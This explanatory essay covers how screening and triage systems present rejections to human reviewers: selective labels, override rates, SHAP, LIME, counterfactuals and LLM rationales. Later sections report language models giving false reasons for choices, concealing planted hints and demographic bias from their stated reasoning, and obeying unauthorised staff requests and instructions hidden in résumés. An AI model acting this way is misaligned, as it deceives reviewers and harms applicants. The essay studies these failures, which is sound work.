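# How automated screening and triage systems should explain their decisions to human reviewers

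## Screening systems that reject most cases, and the people who check them

Automated screening software sorts cases into a few that go forward and many that do not. The cases may be job applications, research proposals, security alerts or reports of suspected child neglect. Triage software ranks cases by urgency or priority, and the low-ranked ones wait or get no attention. With either kind of software, an organisation may give a person, called the reviewer, the power to confirm or change the outcome of a case. The organisation usually relies on the reviewer to catch the software's mistakes.

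The main concern is false rejection, in which the system turns down a suitable or urgent case or ranks it too low. Reviewers rarely have time to study every file from scratch, so which mistakes they catch depends a good deal on what the system shows them. It might show only a verdict, a score, a list of reasons, a paragraph of prose, or figures on how often its past rejections were wrong. Researchers disagree about which of these helps.

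### One case from start to finish

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child neglect and maltreatment. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the route a report takes.

When someone phones to report a family, the software pulls the county's records on the children and adults involved. These contain hundreds of data elements, covering demographics and earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services. For each child, one statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the family again. The software converts each estimate to a whole number from 1 to 20 and shows the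 worker the highest score across both models and all the children. If any child's placement score is 18 or higher, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker weighs this information against what the caller said, checks the records if necessary, and decides whether the county should investigate. A supervisor must approve any decision to turn down a report with the mandatory label.

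The stages are input, score, cut-off, explanation, reviewer and final decision. In Allegheny, the explanation gives reviewers little information. A displayed score of 19 may come from either model and from any child in the report, and reviewers can't tell which from the number alone. Other systems provide more, from lists of the inputs that raised or lowered a score to a written justification.

### Which cases the reviewer sees

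In Allegheny, a person sees the score and decides every case. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish research funder, people check every rejection the model makes. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot. According to the news outlet Science|Business, a specially trained model screened out around one in six applications to a biomedical call, and two human reviewers checked whether those rejections were fair. In the 2025 round, the model flagged 122 of 714 applications, and the reviewers reinstated 46 and left 76 rejected, according to the news report *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The reviewers therefore disagreed with 38% of the model's rejections, though this figure doesn't establish whether they or the model were right in those 46 cases.

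Some screening systems show reviewers only the cases they pass. Agents4Science, a venue for papers with AI agents as their main authors, worked this way. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reorganising peer review, reports that three language models scored 253 submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts reviewed the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more and accepted 48. No expert saw the other 174, so nobody knows how many of them the experts would have accepted.

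Hiring can work the same way when there are many applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications scored from 2018 to 2022 by pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tests. Applicants played online games. For each client, pymetrics built a model from the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counted as "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections that no person is likely to look at, because the average position drew 2,404 applications. That is an inference from volume, and they note that some clients preferred finer bands to a single cutoff, but a hiring manager seems unlikely to read the thousand lowest-scoring applications.

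The remaining arrangement is review on appeal, in which the rejection stands and no reviewer opens the file unless somebody contests it. Reviewers therefore see only cases where someone learned of the rejection, suspected a mistake and thought a complaint worth the trouble. A rejected security alert has no applicant who could appeal, and a child whose case the hotline turned down is in no position to do so.

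These systems reject anywhere from about a sixth of cases, at la Caixa, to 69%, at Agents4Science. A system that only ranks cases can also cause false rejections if reviewers stop before the end of the list. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at a national platform for academic vacancies that proposes an order in which to read CVs; the hiring committee makes every decision. In a test on 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant to the post, a committee reading in the tool's order would reach 95% of the relevant candidates after 49% of the pile. In an arbitrary order, it would have to read 95% of the pile. A committee that stopped at 49% would have much less to read, but it would miss about seven relevant candidates and would have turned the ranking into a cut-off without anyone choosing one.

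### Trust, reliance and override

Reviewers' opinions of a system can differ from how they use it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022; XAI means explainable artificial intelligence) follows the researchers Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the reviewer's belief that the system will decide well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is following the system's recommendation, whatever the reviewer says about trust, and anyone with access to the decisions can count how often it happens.

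Reviewers can rely on a system too much, by following it when it is wrong (overreliance), or too little, by departing from it when it is right (underreliance). An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers override.

Automation bias, which is narrower than overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting errors into omissions, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commissions, where a person acts on a bad recommendation and ignores contrary information. A reviewer makes an error of omission by never opening a strong application because it falls below the cutoff, and an error of commission by opening it, reading "reject" and signing without weighing the applicant's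 record. Following a wrong recommendation is not automation bias if the file held no sign of the mistake. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it err.

People can rely on a system they don't trust, although trust often does drive reliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, a 2026 interview and think-aloud study, found students who relied heavily on AI despite having a low opinion of its accuracy. One participant called AI terrible at mathematics; another remark was that it was the only option at two in the morning. Students choosing whom to ask for help are in a different situation from reviewers checking rejections, but reviewers can also lack a practical alternative. A reviewer who has one afternoon to clear thousands of files will follow the system whether or not she trusts it.

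A worker may also turn down a high-scoring report while having full confidence in the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that in Allegheny, predicted risk is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate. For example, a recent investigation may already have examined the same concerns.

Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance, since a reviewer who would have rejected the case anyway has not relied on the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and in 20 of them participants decided first, saw the advice, and then decided again. Researchers can then tell whether participants changed their minds or already agreed with the advice. When a working system shows its verdict immediately, the reviewer makes no initial judgement to compare with the final one.

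### Ten thousand applications

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 500 are suitable. The system advances 800, of whom 400 are suitable. A reviewer checking the 9,200 rejections would then be looking for the 100 suitable people among them.

| | Advanced | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Unsuitable | 400 | 9,100 | 9,500 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The system has rejected a fifth of the suitable people, 100 in all. They make up only 1.1% of its 9,200 rejections, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would still confirm 98.9% of the rejections.

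A reviewer who confirms every rejection unread has an override rate of zero, about one percentage point below a perfect reviewer's, and is right on 98.9% of rejections. A reviewer who reinstates 100 rejected applicants at random has exactly the same override rate as a perfect reviewer, but on average finds only one suitable person. A low override rate therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful, and matching the perfect reviewer's rate shows very little either. To judge a reviewer, one has to know which cases they overrode and whether the system had got those cases wrong.

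Overall accuracy doesn't help either. The system makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases (400 applicants wrongly advanced and 100 wrongly rejected), so it is 95% accurate. A system that rejected all 10,000 applicants would also be 95% accurate, because its only errors would be the 500 applicants who should have advanced.

The general formula is short. If a share *p* of applicants is suitable, the system misses a fraction *m* of the suitable ones, and it advances a share *a* of everybody, then the proportion of rejections that are wrong is

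$$\frac{p\,m}{1-a} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.92} \approx 0.011.$$

If the system were twice as bad, missing 200 suitable people while still advancing 800, the proportion of rejections that were mistakes would rise to 2.2%. That would be much worse for the applicants, but a reviewer checking a hundred rejections wouldn't notice the change, because they would contain about two mistakes instead of about one.

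Reading all 9,200 rejections would also take 460 hours, assuming three minutes a file, which is low for many kinds of case. A reviewer who reads them in no particular order goes through an average of 92 files, or more than four and a half hours of work, for each false rejection among them.

With these numbers, the errors a reviewer can correct depend on which cases he sees. A reviewer who sees every recommendation can in principle correct all 500 errors. One who sees only the 800 advanced cases can correct the 400 wrong advances but none of the 100 false rejections, however careful he is. If review happens only on appeal, and one rejected applicant in twenty appeals regardless of merit, the reviewer gets 460 files with five suitable applicants among them, and the other 95 stay rejected. Suitable applicants may be more likely to appeal than others, which would help, but they would have to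 be far more likely to appeal to change the result much.

### Why experience teaches little about false rejections

Reviewers can reasonably hope to learn over time where the system wrongly advances applicants, because the employer finds out at interview or once the unsuitable applicant starts the job. Wrong rejections are harder to learn from, since a suitable applicant who is rejected goes elsewhere and usually nobody at the organisation hears of her again.

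*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this difficulty its name in machine learning. Selective labels are outcomes that can be observed only for cases that somebody let through. In the paper's example, bail, a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether he will come back for his hearing. Bail data therefore show outcomes only for people whom judges thought safe to release, and a model that is accurate for them may not be as accurate for the people kept in jail.

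*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) observes that the same gap appears wherever decisions let some people in and keep others out. The résumé data in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) included the demographics of every applicant, but showed offers and hires only for those the firm had interviewed. A version of this problem has been known in medicine for decades as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that if doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, estimates of a cheaper test's performance can be biased, because the patients without a definitive result are not a random group. The problem also affects evaluations of a replacement for the current process because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the current process produced the data for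 the evaluation.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed one partial remedy, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants a lenient judge released, a large group with known outcomes. They then use the algorithm to pick the riskiest of these defendants for detention until it is as strict as a stricter judge, and compare how many of the people still released under each miss their hearings. This works if the judges drew similar cases and differed in leniency. A single program that applies one cut-off to everyone provides no such differences, and there are no outcomes for cases below the cut-off.

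Institutions rarely get to observe how the people they rejected would have performed. The University of Texas's medical school in Houston did after a new law in 1979 required it to take 50 extra students towards the end of its admissions round. The school had already rejected them, largely on impressions from unstructured interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) recounts that after medical training and one postgraduate year, the 50 did not differ meaningfully in attrition, academic performance, clinical performance or honours from the students the school had originally chosen. A sample of 50 people at one school is small enough to miss moderate differences, and the screeners were human. But without the law, the school would have had no reason to doubt its interviews, because it could observe only the students it had picked.

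In the example of 10,000 applications, after one round the reviewers have met up to 400 people the system should have rejected and none of the 100 it wrongly rejected. This one-sided experience makes the system seem too lenient. If the organisation responds by raising the cut-off, it will probably lose more suitable applicants, and the outcomes it normally collects will not show the loss.

### Four views of what to tell the reviewer

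Some researchers would give reviewers the system's reasons, because a person who can see why the system rejected a case can recognise a bad reason. Others would withhold persuasive reasons, especially fluent prose from a language model, because a good justification can convince reviewers to accept a wrong decision as easily as a right one. Another approach is to make reviewers weigh the evidence, for instance by asking for their judgement before showing them the system's decision. Some would base trust in the system on audits, in which people fully review a random sample of rejections and estimate how many were wrong.

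Much of the disagreement is about whether reading a reason helps a reviewer pick out the 100 false rejections from the 9,100 sound ones, or just makes her more comfortable with all 9,200. That depends partly on faithfulness, meaning how closely a stated reason matches what actually produced the decision. It also depends on effort, because independent judgement may well catch more errors, but the reviewer has to keep it up through 91 correct rejections for every wrong one. Audits can measure how often a system fails, which an explanation of one case may not be able to show, but the reviewer can't tell from that rate which files to reopen.

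Experiments have not settled the matter. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which attempts to improve people's reliance on AI advice had a positive effect, five in which they had a negative effect and six in which they had no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, who may not behave much like experienced grants officers or hotline workers.

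## The forms an explanation of a rejection can take

Take one applicant for a maintenance job in which an electrical licence counts for a lot but isn't compulsory. The screening system scores everyone with a formula:

$$\text{score} = 26 + 3 \times \text{years of experience} + 20 \times \text{licence} - 5 \times \text{employment gap}$$

The licence and gap terms are each 1 if the applicant has one and 0 if not. Anyone who scores 60 or more goes forward. This applicant has nine years of experience, no licence and an employment gap, so she scores 26 + 27 + 0 − 5 = 48, and the system rejects her. The average applicant has five years of experience, 75% of applicants hold the licence and 20% have a gap. The average score is therefore 55.

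Few real systems are this simple, but with a known formula we can check each explanation against what actually produced the rejection. The reviewer might see any of these:

| Format | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Reject |
| Score with confidence | 48 (cut-off 60), likely range 43 to 53 |
| Reason code | R07: licence not shown |
| Feature attribution | Average 55; experience +12; no licence −15; employment gap −4; total 48 |
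| Counterfactual | With a licence she would have scored 68 and gone forward |
| Similar past cases | Of the five most similar past applicants, the firm rejected four and advanced one |
| Narrative rationale | "Solid hands-on experience, but the candidate does not show the licence this role calls for, and a break in employment raises questions about current practice." |

### Verdicts and scores

When a system rejects an applicant for scoring 48 against a threshold of 60, a bare verdict leaves out both numbers. The reviewer can't tell an applicant who scored 59 from one who scored 12, and can check the verdict only by judging the file from scratch.

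In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) show that a yes-or-no verdict can hide differences between résumés that a score reveals. They generated résumés for 14 jobs in India, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, which made 210 résumés. Four language models judged every version 20 times. For a backend software job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. When asked for a yes or a no, the same model shortlisted every version every time.

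A score shows how far an applicant fell short, so the reviewer can see that a 48 is 12 points below a cut-off of 60. The reviewer also needs to know the model's scale. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off at which each model's scores best matched its own yes-or-no decisions, and found 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the remaining two. A score of 60 would therefore mean "shortlist" with two of the models and "reject" with the other two. For one of the models with a cut-off of 73, even that cut-off matched the decisions only loosely, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the yeses and on the noes) of 78%.

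A range beside a score, such as 43 to 53, usually describes how stable the score is. The developer refits the formula on many random samples of the past data, scores the applicant each time and reports the spread. With a language model, the developer can instead request the score repeatedly. The spread can be large. In one of Roy and colleagues' comparisons, two copies of a weakened résumé that differed only in the surname scored 55 and 78, although the study found no significant effect of surname category overall. A reviewer who saw only the 55 would have had no reason to suspect that a nearly identical résumé could score 23 points higher. Even a narrow range doesn't show that a score is right, because a system can give the same wrong score every time.

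A probability predicts how often an outcome will occur. If a system gives a group of applicants a 20% chance of being suitable, about a fifth of them should turn out to be suitable. A system that meets this standard is calibrated. Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, trained models on 620,729 emergency visits to predict at triage whether the hospital would admit the patient. Their best model's probabilities were too high. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which passes each prediction through an S-shaped curve whose two parameters are fitted to held-out data. Their curve turns a raw prediction of 50% into about 32%. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), fell from 0.146 to 0.134. The order of the patients stayed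 the same, because a higher raw prediction always gives a higher corrected one.

An emergency department can correct its triage system's stated confidence because it records whether each patient was admitted. An employer sees outcomes only for applicants who got through (the "selective labels" problem), so the confidence its system states in a rejection is usually based on those applicants. Unless somebody has checked rejected cases, reviewers should probably treat "90% sure" beside a rejection as describing the model rather than the applicant.

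### Reason codes

A reason code is an entry from a fixed list, such as "licence not shown" or "insufficient experience". Some systems attach one when an application breaks a rule. Others calculate which inputs lowered the applicant's score most and look up the matching entries. Reason codes are perhaps the easiest of the short formats to act on, because a reviewer who sees "licence not shown" can open the file and check whether the software missed a licence.

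The calculation needs a reference point, though, and which one the developer chooses can change the main reason given. Compared with the average applicant, the rejected applicant lost 15 points for the missing licence, 4 for the gap and none for experience. Suppose the system gives credit for up to 16 years of experience, and the developer compares her with the best possible application. She then loses 21 points for experience (seven missing years at three points each), 20 for the licence and 5 for the gap. The leading code would be "insufficient experience", even though she has nearly twice the average experience. Both calculations are correct, and the reviewer can't tell from the code which one the developer used. The code also doesn't show that she missed the cut-off by 12 points.

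Language models can explain a rejection by filling in a rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, but the entries may be wrong. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications, the weakest of four models detected 26% of the removals and the strongest detected 87%. Missing a removal would help the applicant. Overlooking a qualification that is in the file matters more for false rejections, and the results there were more encouraging, since all four models reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added.

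### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. The most common method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. SHAP is the best-known software for calculating these shares.

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the score one would expect knowing only the inputs in the set $S$ and averaging over applicants for the rest. The share that goes to input $i$ is

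$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

For someone who knows nothing about the applicant, the best guess is the average, 55. The guess changes as they learn facts one at a time, and the bracket is the change when they learn fact $i$ after the facts in $S$. Since they could learn the facts in any order, the formula averages this change over all the orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$.

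For the licence there are four possible sets of earlier facts:

| Known already | Guess before | Guess after learning she has no licence | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 40 | −15 | 1/3 |
| Experience | 67 | 52 | −15 | 1/6 |
| Gap | 51 | 36 | −15 | 1/6 |
| Experience and gap | 63 | 48 | −15 | 1/3 |

The change is always −15, so the average is −15 too. Whenever a score is a plain sum, the formula simplifies to the input's weight times its difference from its average. This gives 20 × (0 − 0.75) = −15 for the licence, 3 × (9 − 5) = +12 for experience, and −5 × (1 − 0.2) = −4 for the gap. Adding these shares to 55 gives the exact score: 55 + 12 − 15 − 4 = 48.

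In many models the inputs interact, so the order in which the reader learns of them matters. Suppose a missing licence lowered the guess by 15 points if the reader learned of it before the gap and by 21 if afterwards. SHAP would report the average, −18, which matches neither change. The number of sets of inputs also doubles with every added input. Three inputs give eight sets, but the 23 inputs in Brown and colleagues' model give about 8.4 million, so practical software relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

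The reviewer can use an attribution to check whether the listed facts are true and ask whether they should count. He might learn from the file that the gap was parental leave, and he can see that it made only a small difference. But he can't tell whether the weights are sound, because an attribution only describes the model. A missing licence can lower the score by 15 points in a model that greatly exaggerates how much licences matter on the job.

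A large attribution is also not always independent evidence. In Brown and colleagues' emergency model, the most influential input was the Emergency Severity Index, the urgency level from 1 to 5 that staff assign on arrival. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some other inputs, such as the complaint category, may also reflect the triage nurse's judgement. A reviewer who reads that a patient was ranked low mainly because of a low urgency level is therefore partly reading a colleague's opinion, which may itself need review.

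### Counterfactual explanations

Getting a licence would have changed the applicant's licence value from 0 to 1 and raised her score by 20 points, from 48 to 68. A reviewer who reads the attribution as advice and adds back the missing 15 points would get 63, which is too low because the −15 compares her with an average in which a quarter of people also have no licence.

A counterfactual explanation answers the question directly. The software looks for the smallest change that would have altered the decision. If $x$ is the application, $f$ the scoring formula and $d$ a measure of how different two applications are, it solves

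$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 60.$$

The applicant scored 48 and needs 60. A licence would add 20 points, which is enough on its own, and four more years of experience would add exactly the 12 she needs. Closing the gap would add only 5 points, but closing it and gaining three more years of experience would bring her to 62.

So several counterfactuals are true, but the reviewer normally sees only one. Which one depends on $d$, because the developer decided how many years of experience count as the same size of change as one licence. A reviewer who reads "with four more years of experience she would have gone forward" is unlikely to look for a licence. Reviewers can also easily mistake a counterfactual for a judgement about what the job requires. It shows where the system's boundary is, but not whether the boundary is in the right place.

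Still, anyone with access to the system can test an explanation in this format. They can add the licence to the file, run the system again, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Similar past cases

The software finds similar cases by measuring the distance between this application and every past one, then shows the nearest few and their outcomes. The reviewer can compare whole files instead of weights. If the firm advanced someone last year with the same experience and no licence, the reviewer has a reason to ask why this applicant is different.

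The choice of neighbours also depends on the distance measure. A measure that gives the licence little weight will find quite different neighbours from one that gives it a lot. The firm rejected four of this applicant's five nearest neighbours and never found out how well they would have done the job, so their records show that the firm has been consistent but not whether it was right. If the same software also made those earlier decisions, the four rejections give a reviewer no independent evidence that this one is correct.

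Some systems copy the majority decision among the nearest cases, so these neighbours determine the result. More often, a different model scores the applicant and the software retrieves the neighbours afterwards, but the display can look identical with either method.

### Narrative rationales

A narrative rationale is a justification in ordinary prose, usually written by a language model. In one common arrangement, the model puts another system's numbers into words, and the reviewer can check the prose against the attribution to see whether the right factors appear in the right order. In the other, the model judges the application itself and writes its own reasons, before or after the verdict, so the reviewer has no separate numbers to compare with the prose.

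Unlike the other formats, prose can describe how inputs combine, cite a line of the résumé, or note that a qualification from abroad is equivalent. The reviewer can check any such claim against the file. But the sample rationale in the table gives the licence and the employment gap about equal space, even though the licence lowered the score nearly four times as much. The writer also made up the phrase "raises questions about current practice", which has no basis in the formula, because it sounds like something a recruiter would think.

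Language models do this in tests as well. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés with identical relevant qualifications and allowed them to decline to choose. Some models that chose anyway described the two as equally qualified, then gave a false reason for picking one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. The researchers inspected the outputs by hand and don't report how often this happened. A reviewer who had only the rejected résumé couldn't have caught that mistake.

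### When attribution methods disagree

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently, and sometimes neither is wrong. LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, fits a simple linear formula to the system's behaviour around the case and reports the coefficients. If nobody rescales the inputs, the coefficients for our applicant would be 20 for the licence, −5 for the gap and 3 for each year of experience. Both methods rank the licence first by size, but LIME would rank the gap above experience, while SHAP does the opposite. The licence also has opposite signs, because LIME reports the effect of holding one (+20) and SHAP reports the effect of this applicant not holding one (−15).

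Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave the problem its name and proposed ways of measuring it. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations share:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}.$$

When $k = 2$, our applicant's two lists share only the licence, so feature agreement is 1/2. Rank agreement is stricter because it also requires the shared inputs to be in the same position. When all three inputs are included, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 1/3.

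Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Almost all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, as the example above suggests, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most and in which direction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of their responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A hiring manager can't be expected to choose between two explanations when specialists can't. In practice the vendor chooses a method, and the reviewer never learns that another would have given a different list.

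Clinicians seem less troubled by this. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. They showed each participant two patient cases, each with two lists of the three main factors behind the warning, calculated by different methods. For the first patient, the vital sign that had set off the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other. For the second, both lists included the right sign but ranked it differently.

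The clinicians weren't much concerned by the discrepancies as long as the warning was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and several pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same decision. One senior doctor said, "The fact they don't agree is not [an issue]," but added that they would be less certain if a factor was out of context.

That attitude is sensible at a bedside, but it doesn't carry over easily to rejections. Rahman and colleagues showed the clinicians only correct predictions, so they never saw a case where a strange explanation was a sign of a wrong prediction. An alert also brings someone who can examine the patient, whereas after a rejection normally nobody looks further. And 12 of the 14 clinicians connected their trust with how well the tool fitted their own thinking, which tests whether an explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation can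 still be a poor description of what the model did.

### Whether a written rationale states what drove the verdict

Faithfulness is a harder problem for a language model's rationale, because the model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls such self-explanations "questionably faithful" and says they are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It is equally critical of the tests of faithfulness. Many of them delete words from the input and check whether the answer changes, but a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

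One way to test a model's explanation is to plant a cause for its answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed in that answer; another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young then had another language model judge whether the reasoning text acknowledged relying on the hint.

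Models acknowledged hints in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. The last result is a concern for screening, where a model may well see an earlier verdict on the same applicant.

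These percentages are uncertain. A second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while an earlier test with the same design by Chen and colleagues (2025) found 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints and looser judging explain part of the gap.

For a reviewer, the most important comparison is between the reasoning text a model produces while working towards an answer and the answer the user reads. A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested as résumé screeners, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A reviewer who receives only a closing paragraph may therefore miss information that the system wrote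 in its reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to all hint tests. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to reconsider an option and find real arguments for it, and those arguments would then be part of the cause of its answer. An explanation that left out the professor's opinion would be incomplete rather than false, but that opinion may be what a reviewer looking for mistakes most needs to know about.

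Hiring tests give some support to the objection that a model's stated reasons can omit something that affected its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real résumés while varying signals of race and gender, such as the name. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. They searched the models' stated reasons by keyword and with a language model, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the reasoning for the 63 résumés on which changing only the demographic signal flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

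*Thought Branches* (2025) examined the same kind of bias and found that the models' reasoning did show traces of it. The study sorted the sentences in that reasoning into 16 groups, such as sentences calling a candidate overqualified, and checked which groups appeared more often for a Black woman than for a white man with the same résumé. On average across eight résumés, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the effect on the decision, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight. The written reasons may therefore well have contributed to the decision. The bias lay in which candidates received which objections, and a reviewer can't see that in a single file, where an objection such as "overqualified" looks normal.

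Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning steps and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases, which suggests that the two are loosely connected at best.

A rationale can also leave out a cause that someone introduced deliberately. Roy and colleagues tested how models responded to unauthorised requests from staff, including a request to reject a candidate who met every requirement, and to instructions that applicants had hidden in their résumés. Without safeguards, the models complied with about 65% of the unauthorised requests and about 96% of the hidden instructions. Clear permission rules and a marked boundary around the résumé text cut these rates to 1% and below 6%. After a successful manipulation, the decision, the list of qualifications and the stated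 reasons sometimes contradicted one another. Reviewers can look for such contradictions, for example by rereading any rejection whose checklist shows every requirement as met.

None of this makes self-explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a more practical test, which is whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two respects. A second language model saw the first case and the answer, and predicted the answer to the second case with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

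$$\frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a score of 30%. Scores across 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped the predictor somewhat. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human predictors and made them more confident.

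Much of that information may not be self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanations with those of a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and even less for the other families. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could also give for the same answer. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five predictors, who then got the second case wrong. For example, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

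Developers have also had trouble measuring whether a model's reasoning is faithful. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation for this. Most of the models in these tests are a year or more old, and newer ones may behave differently. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, and Mayne and colleagues found that larger models did better only up to a modest level of ability.

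A reviewer can test the rationale for a single rejection in the same way as a counterfactual. If the rationale cites a missing licence, the reviewer can add one to the résumé and run it again several times, because the answers vary. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose such edits to explain their own decisions, then tested whether the edits changed the decisions. Larger models did better. Prompts that guided the models with a rationale produced smaller edits, closer to the evidence people would pick out, but those edits changed the decision less often. A rerun also tests only the reasons somebody thinks to test. If the surname caused the rejection, adding a licence may still change the decision, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the missing licence was the only reason.

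## The case for giving reviewers the system's reasons

Apart from any legal right to them, reasons matter mainly because they give a reviewer something smaller and more specific to dispute than the outcome. If the screen shows only "reject", she can dispute only the outcome, and she has to back her own opinion against a system that has usually been right. She can add a missing licence to a résumé and rerun the system only if she knows that the licence mattered.

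Reasons can expose facts that the software misread or shouldn't have counted, and they can also reveal that it ignored something important, because the reviewer sees what it considered. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool for predicting when treatment will stop controlling a patient's virus. Several wanted the tool to consider homelessness, because patients without an address have nowhere to receive their medicine. One asked how old the information about a patient's drug use was. Someone who saw only a risk level couldn't have told whether it left out homelessness or relied on old information about drug use.

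All this assumes that the stated reason influenced the decision, which is doubtful for some written rationales. But even an accurate reason is useful only if the reviewer checks it.

### When checking a reason is worth the effort

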